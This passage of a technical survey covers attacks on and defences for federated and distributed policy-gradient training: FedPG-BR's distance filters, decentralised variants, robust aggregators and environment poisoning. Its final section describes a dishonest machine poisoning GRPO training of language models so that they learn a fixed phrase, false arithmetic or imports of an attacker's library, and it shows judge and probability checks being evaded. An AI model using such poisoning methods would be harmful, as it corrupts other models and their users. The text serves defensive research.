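1. **Measure the cost on clean data.** Train with and without the filter, at the cut intended for real use, and record both the return and the computing time. Include a task with rare successes, like the door example.
2. **Vary the corruption but not the cut.** Try $\varepsilon$ = 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, with $\delta$ from 1 to 64, while the filter keeps removing 2%. This shows what happens when the operator's guess is wrong. Repeat part of the sweep with false next states.
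3. **Attack the filter itself.** The attacker should know the code and the settings, and should tune his attack with the filter running. The table below gives a set of attacks to start from.
4. **Compare with simple alternatives.** Run plain TRPO, TRPO with clipped rewards, and TRPO with a random 2% of time steps removed. If clipping does as well as the filter, the gradient scores aren't worth their cost on that task.

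| Attack | Set-up | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Burst | Five false episodes in each of 25 updates | Return during and after the bursts |
| Slow drift | False residuals just inside the cut, always in one direction | Return at the end of a long run |
| Shared shift | A common vector added to 1% of trusted gradients | Length at which the filter finds it |
| Poisoned values | False returns only in states that follow one chosen action | Value error on trusted episodes |
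| Learned attack | Learned reward offsets, with the timing rule of Sun and colleagues | Return, compared with a random attack of the same budget |

For the learned attack, the attacker should predict the learner's next policy after filtering, so that the attack budget is used only on corruption the filter misses. The random attack is a baseline for judging the learned one. Sun and colleagues found that random poisoning sometimes improved the learner's performance, so withstanding it is only weak evidence that the filter works.

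The smallest loss the test can detect depends on the number of seeds. An 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two learners at the usual 5% significance level requires about $16\,(s/\Delta)^2$ runs per learner, where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds. If $s$ is 10% of the return, the test can detect a 10% loss with 16 seeds per learner and a 5% loss with 64. With ten seeds, which Sun et al. and Sasnauskas et al. used, it can detect a loss of about 13%. With three, as in the FPG experiments, it can detect only losses well above 20%.

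Testing all four learners on all 35 combinations of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ with 16 seeds each would take 2,240 runs. An initial sweep with three seeds takes 420, and the worst setting for each learner can then be repeated with 16 new seeds. The seeds must be new because the worst of 35 noisy results is partly bad luck. Learned attacks also need new seeds, because an attack tested on the runs it was trained on may look stronger than it is.

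## Filtering workers instead of episodes

Many systems collect episodes on many machines at once. If each machine, or worker, sends the operator only the average gradient of its episodes, the operator can't inspect single episodes and has to accept or reject the worker as a whole. Federated reinforcement learning usually works this way, so that hospitals or cars, for example, can train a policy together without sharing raw data.

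Averaging makes a false report easier to spot. In the push-off example, a single honest estimate has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so a false estimate of −20 is only about three standard deviations below the true value of 10. If each worker averages 100 push-offs, the standard deviation of an honest report is 0.95, and −20 is more than 30 standard deviations below the true value. A dishonest worker could still report 7.7, which an honest worker might report by chance, but as one worker in 100 it would move the overall average by only 0.023.

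Knowing the source of each episode also defeats the attack behind the FPG lower bound. In that attack, the adversary falsifies 1% of the outcomes throughout the data, which makes a gamble that succeeds 49.5% of the time look like one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. If the adversary controls particular workers instead, about two in 100 would have to report success every time to produce the same shift, while the other 98 report success 49.5% of the time. A few dozen gambles per worker would be enough to identify the corrupt workers.

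This advantage depends on the corruption being confined to a few machines. If 1% of all episodes are corrupted at random and each worker averages the gradients from 100 episodes, about 63% of workers send a contaminated average, so workers with clean data are no longer the majority.

### The two distance rules of FedPG-BR

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedPG-BR, a policy-gradient method that filters workers. A trusted server coordinates $K$ workers, each with its own copy of the same environment. The method assumes that the gradient from any single episode lies within a distance $\sigma$ of the true gradient, so $\sigma$ is a hard limit here, not a standard deviation. An honest worker's average over its episodes also lies within $\sigma$ of the true gradient, so the averages of two honest workers can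 differ by at most $2\sigma$.

Honest averages usually lie much closer together than that. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any two honest workers that average $B$ episodes each are within $2r$ of each other, where $r=\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$ and $V=2\log(2K/\delta)$. The server filters in five steps:

1. It sends the current policy to all workers. Each honest worker runs $B$ episodes and returns their average gradient, while a dishonest worker can return any vector.
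2. It marks a vector as a candidate if more than $K/2$ of the $K$ vectors, including the vector itself, lie within $2r$ of it.
3. It picks the candidate closest to the candidates' mean as a reference.
4. It keeps every vector within $2r$ of the reference and averages them.
5. If it has kept fewer than $(1-\alpha)K$ workers, where $\alpha$ is the assumed dishonest share, it repeats steps 2 to 4 with $\sigma$ in place of $r$.

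Fan and colleagues call the two versions rule R1, which uses a distance of $2r$, and rule R2, which uses $2\sigma$. With ten workers, 1,000 episodes per worker, and the largest $\delta$ their theorem allows, R1's distance is about $0.33\sigma$.

More than half of the workers must be honest. If only five of ten are honest, an honest worker's vector is guaranteed to have only five vectors nearby, counting itself, but step 2 requires six. If six of the ten are dishonest, they could send identical vectors and make those the only candidates.

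Fan and colleagues state that the filter always keeps the honest workers, and that any dishonest vector it keeps lies within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient. Both claims are correct if the reference comes from an honest worker, but it can come from a dishonest one. Suppose all ten vectors lie on a line, with positions measured from the true gradient in units of $r$. Six honest workers are at 1, one honest worker is at −1, and the dishonest ones are at 3, 3 and 1.2. All ten are candidates and their mean is 1.22, so the dishonest vector at 1.2 becomes the reference. The server then keeps everything between −0.8 and 3.2, so it keeps all three dishonest workers and drops the honest one at −1. Because it has kept nine workers, it never reaches R2. When the reference is dishonest, the triangle inequality guarantees only that the kept vectors lie within $5\sigma$ of the true gradient. This should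 change the constants in the theorem but not its form.

A bigger weakness comes from the number of parameters, because Euclidean distance combines the noise from all of them. If honest noise is equal in all directions of a 100,000-parameter policy, its total length is about 316 times its size in any single direction. A dishonest worker can submit a gradient with an error of that length in one harmful direction and still be no further from the honest workers than they are from one another. If three of ten workers did this in the same direction, they would shift the average by about 95 times one honest worker's noise in that direction.

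### The FedPG-BR update and its guarantee

After filtering, the server has an average gradient $\mu$ for the policy $\theta_0$ that it sent out. It then takes a series of smaller steps, on average $B/b$ of them. For each step it runs $b$ episodes of its own with the current policy $\theta_n$ and moves along

$$v_n=\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Bigl[g(\tau_j\mid\theta_n)-\omega_j\,g(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)\Bigr]+\mu .$$

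Here $g(\tau_j\mid\theta)$ is the gradient from episode $\tau_j$, and $\omega_j$ is the probability of that episode under $\theta_0$ divided by its probability under $\theta_n$. The bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the start of the round. Both of its terms use the same episode and nearly the same policy, so most of the noise cancels. False data can enter only through $\mu$, but the server adds $\mu$ at every step, so any bias that gets past the filter is added about $B$ times when $b=1$.

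For a policy drawn at random from $T$ rounds, Fan and colleagues prove

$$\mathbb E\|\nabla J\|^2\le\frac{2\Psi\,(J^*-J_0)}{T B^{1/3}}+\frac{8\sigma^2}{B}\cdot\frac{1/K+12\,\alpha^2V}{(1-\alpha)^2},$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible return, $J_0$ the initial return and $\Psi$ a constant that depends on the smoothness of the problem. The part with $12\,\alpha^2V$ is the cost of dishonest workers. Unlike FPG's corruption term, it shrinks as each worker collects more episodes. The constants are large, though. With three dishonest workers in ten, this part is about $4\sigma^2$ at $B=100$, and reducing it to $0.01\sigma^2$ takes about 63,000 episodes per worker in every round. With ten honest workers, the whole second term reaches $0.01\sigma^2$ at $B=80$.

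The number of episodes each worker needs for a given accuracy is proportional to $K^{-2/3}+\alpha^{4/3}$, where $K$ is the number of workers and $\alpha$ is the share who are dishonest. Ignoring constants, each of ten honest workers needs 22% as many episodes as a worker training alone. If three of the ten are dishonest, each worker needs 42% as many. Adding workers can't reduce this below 20% if the dishonest share stays the same.

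In Fan and colleagues' experiments, each averaged over ten runs, three of ten workers were dishonest. They sent random vectors, took random actions, or sent their true gradient multiplied by −2.5. That multiplier is just large enough to reverse a plain average, since seven honest gradients and three flipped ones average to −0.05 times the honest gradient. On Half-Cheetah, two standard policy-gradient methods with plain averaging did worse under each attack than a worker training alone, and random actions stopped them from learning at all. FedPG-BR did about as well under attack as it did with ten honest workers.

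They also tested attackers who know how the filter works. The three attackers estimate the true gradient and $\sigma$ from their own gradients, then all send the estimated gradient plus an offset of three times the estimated $\sigma$. FedPG-BR performed only slightly worse under this attack. But a vector $3\sigma$ from the true gradient passes R2 with an honest reference only if that reference lies a full $\sigma$ from the true gradient in the same direction. Attackers who used a slightly smaller offset might pass the filter more often and do more damage.

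### Training without a central server

FedPG-BR relies on a server that never fails or becomes compromised. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) removes the server. In its method, DecByzPG, every worker collects gradients from all the others, combines them with a robust average and updates its own copy of the policy. The paper also replaces the hard limit on every episode's gradient with a weaker assumption that limits only the variance of the gradients.

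A dishonest worker can send a different gradient to each recipient, which makes the honest workers' copies of the parameters diverge. The workers therefore run an *averaging agreement* after each update. They exchange parameters several times, and each exchange at least halves the largest difference between the honest copies. With 13 workers and 100,000 parameters, an exchange takes 156 messages and about 62 MB in total. Ten exchanges shrink the differences about a thousandfold and send about 620 MB per update.

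The guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of the workers to be dishonest, and it is weaker than one might expect from FedPG-BR's success in experiments. To reduce the gradient's length to $\nu$, a lone worker using the same variance-reduction method needs on the order of $1/\nu^3$ episodes. DecByzPG's bound for each worker includes a term of order $\alpha^{3/2}/\nu^4$. With three dishonest workers in 13, and ignoring constants, this term alone exceeds the lone worker's requirement once $\nu$ is below about 0.11. The theory therefore doesn't show that joining the group helps when $\nu$ is small.

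Joining did help in experiments with 13 workers, three of them dishonest. The tasks were CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and LunarLander, where it lands a simulated spacecraft. Under all three attacks, DecByzPG learned faster than an unattacked worker training alone, and nearly as well as plain averaging did without an attack.

When the dishonest workers took random actions, plain averaging hardly suffered on CartPole but failed on LunarLander. Jordan and colleagues report that simple environments often tolerate such attacks without any defence, so surviving random actions on CartPole is weak evidence that a method works. They therefore added two stronger attacks, and plain averaging failed on CartPole under both. In the first, dishonest workers send very large noise. In the second, they cancel the honest gradients, which requires each of the three dishonest workers to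 send about −3.3 times the honest average.

### Convergence to the best policy

A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the gradient is also zero for a robot that never reaches the door. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the optimality gap instead. In its method, each worker keeps a running average of the gradients from all its past episodes and corrects it whenever the policy changes. Honest workers therefore agree more closely as training goes on. The server combines the running averages robustly and uses only the direction of the result, so a huge vector can't lengthen the step.

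With $N$ workers and $T$ updates, the gap is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\,O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac1N\log T}+\lambda\sqrt{\log(NT)}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ measures how badly the policy's features represent the advantages. The combined vector differs from the honest average by at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. The effect of dishonest workers goes to zero as training gets longer, as long as they are a minority and the same workers are honest throughout. FedPG-BR collects fresh gradients from each worker in every round, so the set of dishonest workers can change.

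The result also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix to stay above some positive constant. For a two-action policy with one parameter and a feature of size 1, the Fisher matrix is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one action. This falls from 0.25 at $p=50\%$ to 0.004 at $p=99.6\%$, so the policy has to keep some randomness.

Ganesh and colleagues list $\lambda$ for six ways to combine the vectors. Their formulas give these values for a large neural network:

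| Method | How it combines the vectors | $\lambda$, 3 of 10 dishonest | $\lambda$, 3 of 100 dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum diameter averaging | Averages the most tightly packed subset | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drops the extremes and averages | 2.3 | 0.61 |
| Mean around the median | For each parameter, averages the values nearest the median | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Median | Takes the median for each parameter | 3.8 | 10 |
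| Krum | Picks the vector closest to its neighbours | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Minimum diameter averaging has the best bound of the three methods, but it generally has to search through subsets of workers. Ten workers give 120 subsets of seven, whereas 100 workers with 30 dishonest ones give about $3\times10^{25}$ subsets of 70. The trimmed mean and the mean around the median need little more computation than a plain average. Ganesh and colleagues describe all three methods as optimal in the number of workers, but for the latter two this description assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as workers are added. A policy with 100,000 parameters would need about 25,000 honest workers before that asymptotic result applied.

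In tests with three dishonest workers in ten, all six methods reached the maximum score on CartPole. On a harder pendulum task, only minimum diameter averaging reached it under every attack. The random-action attack was harder to filter than the others because it changes the gradients only indirectly, even though it can do little harm to a plain average.

### Workers with unequal amounts of data

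All these methods weight workers equally. If the server instead weighted them by their number of episodes, a dishonest worker could gain influence by overstating its count. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem for averages of single numbers. The server computes a confidence interval around each worker's average and finds the largest group of workers whose intervals all share a point. It then averages the group's reports, weighted by sample size.

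Before doing so, it caps each worker's sample size at the $(2\alpha m+1)$-th largest, where $m$ is the number of workers and $\alpha$ is the share that are dishonest. If eight honest workers have 100 samples each and two dishonest ones claim a million each, the cap is the fifth-largest size, which is 100. An honest worker with a million samples would also lose most of its weight, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this loss.

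When every worker has $n$ samples with a spread of $\sigma$, the error is of order

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac1{\sqrt m}+\alpha\right),$$

up to logarithms. Collecting 100 times as much data per worker therefore divides the error by ten, including the part that dishonest workers cause. If the same corruption hit individual samples with no record of their source, the $\alpha$ part would stay at $\sigma\alpha$ however much data arrived.

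Chen and colleagues use the estimator, which they call COW in the published version, to compute action values in environments with finitely many states. Their algorithm isn't a policy-gradient method, and applying the estimator separately to each parameter of a neural network would let small errors add up across parameters.

### A false environment behind an honest calculation

An attacker can corrupt a worker's message by corrupting the data the worker trains on. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) describes an attacker who buys a participating device and feeds its sensors false signals, so that the device trains correctly on false rewards and sends the result.

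The attacker shifts the rewards in the direction that lowers the worker's own objective fastest, while keeping the overall size of the change within a budget. With the paper's budget of 1, a change spread evenly over 100 steps would be 0.1 per step. When the worker also trains a value function, the attacker trains one on the false rewards to send to the server and a private one on the true rewards to decide which false rewards will do the most harm.

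Ma and colleagues tested systems of three or four workers with one attacker. When the workers used PPO, the attack clearly lowered returns, and did so far more than random changes to the rewards. The results were less consistent with a simpler policy-gradient method; on a pendulum task, for example, the difference from clean training was small.

These experiments don't show whether a distance rule would have helped, because the server took a plain average. Any vector that a false environment can produce is one that a dishonest worker could have sent directly, so FedPG-BR's theorem would cover this attack if its other assumptions held. They don't quite hold here, because each worker trains for 50 local steps before it reports. Honest workers can drift apart during those steps, which makes the attacker harder to distinguish from them.

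The attack is a better test of defences that check a worker's calculation, because the calculation contains no error. Ma and colleagues propose weighting each worker by how well its policy performs. The server then needs a trustworthy way to measure performance, such as its own environment.

### When honest workers face different environments

FedPG-BR, DecByzPG and the method of Ganesh and colleagues all assume that honest workers have identical environments, but real workers often have different ones. Suppose seven robots walk on carpet and three on ice, and the true gradients for the two surfaces differ by $0.5\sigma$. More data reduces the noise in each robot's average but not this difference. R1's distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt B$ and falls below $0.5\sigma$ once each robot runs more than about 400 episodes per round. The server then drops the ice robots in most rounds. If it is set to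 allow for up to three dishonest workers, the seven robots it keeps are enough, so it doesn't try R2 and the policy learns to walk only on carpet.

Collecting more episodes makes this failure more likely. Allowing a larger distance would keep the ice robots, but it would also let a dishonest worker send a harmful gradient and pass as a robot on an unusual surface.

No rule based only on the gradients can determine whether outlying workers are honest. For example, a server might receive seven gradients at one point and three at another, a distance $D$ away. The correct average is $0.3D$ from the seven if the three are honest, and at the seven if they are not. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so any estimate it makes is off by at least $0.15D$ in one of them.

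If the server knows which robots walk on ice, it can filter each group separately. But each group then needs its own honest majority, so two dishonest robots can take over a group of three. Fan et al. and Ganesh et al. both leave the case where workers differ to future research.

### Language models trained on other machines' text

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* calls GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference data because GRPO needs no outside preference labels. The paper bases this claim on GRPO's design, not on experiments, and explicitly excludes training on responses from untrusted machines. Blagoev and colleagues attack GRPO in that excluded case, so the two papers can both be right.

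In one experiment, four machines trained language models of 1.5 billion parameters, and one of the machines was dishonest. It sent responses with the correct final answer but something unwanted in the reasoning. The scoring program checked only the format and the answer, so these responses earned full reward. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the honest machines' models learned the unwanted part along with the rest.

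| Unwanted behaviour | Result with no defence | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | In nearly all responses within 40 updates | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Arithmetic in which 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Worked until update 50, then the models unlearned it |
| Code that imports the attacker's library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
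| Needlessly long responses | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The attacker gains most when about half of a group's responses are poisoned and the rest earn nothing. If a share $p$ of the responses is poisoned and earns 1 while the others earn 0, GRPO's normalisation gives each poisoned response an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Their total advantage is proportional to $p$ times this, or $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks at $p=\tfrac12$. At $p=0.2$ it is still 80% of the peak. At $p=1$ it is zero, because every response has zero advantage when all rewards are equal. An attacker who controls a whole group therefore does best to fill half of it with gibberish that earns no reward.

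How the machines divide the work affects how much harm a small share of dishonest ones can do. When each machine answered its own prompts, a dishonest machine controlled entire groups of responses, and the arithmetic attack hardly weakened as the share of dishonest machines fell. When all machines contributed responses to the same prompts, the phrase attack failed at very low shares.

Both defences check responses rather than gradients. The probability check rejects a response if any token is outside the shared model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. It missed the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2+2=". The judge, a separate model with 14 billion parameters, sets the reward to zero if it classifies a response as malicious. When it reasoned step by step, it accepted only 1.5% of the false-arithmetic responses and 3.8% of those with the phrase,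 but it also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions. Without the reasoning, it accepted 95% of the good solutions and 86% of the responses with the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who write their responses to fool the judge.

If all machines run the same model with bit-for-bit reproducible arithmetic and publish their random seeds, any machine can in principle check another's response exactly by regenerating it and comparing the two. Blagoev and colleagues describe this option but didn't build it.

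They argue against discarding responses with unusual rewards, because early in training the model learns from rare successes, as in the door example. Such a filter would also miss these attacks, since a poisoned response earns the same reward as any other correct one. FPG's episode filter offers no guarantee here either, because its proof holds only when at most 6.25% of the data is false, and here a quarter is.

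A worker filter could tolerate that share. Each machine could compute one gradient per sender from the text it receives and apply a distance rule like FedPG-BR's. Honest senders' gradients should be comparable if all senders answer the same prompts, but if the prompts differ, the gradients differ too, as they do for robots on carpet and ice. A dishonest sender would also have far more room to hide a shift in a model with 1.5 billion parameters than in a small robot policy. Blagoev and colleagues did not test such a filter, so it is unknown whether it would work on language models.
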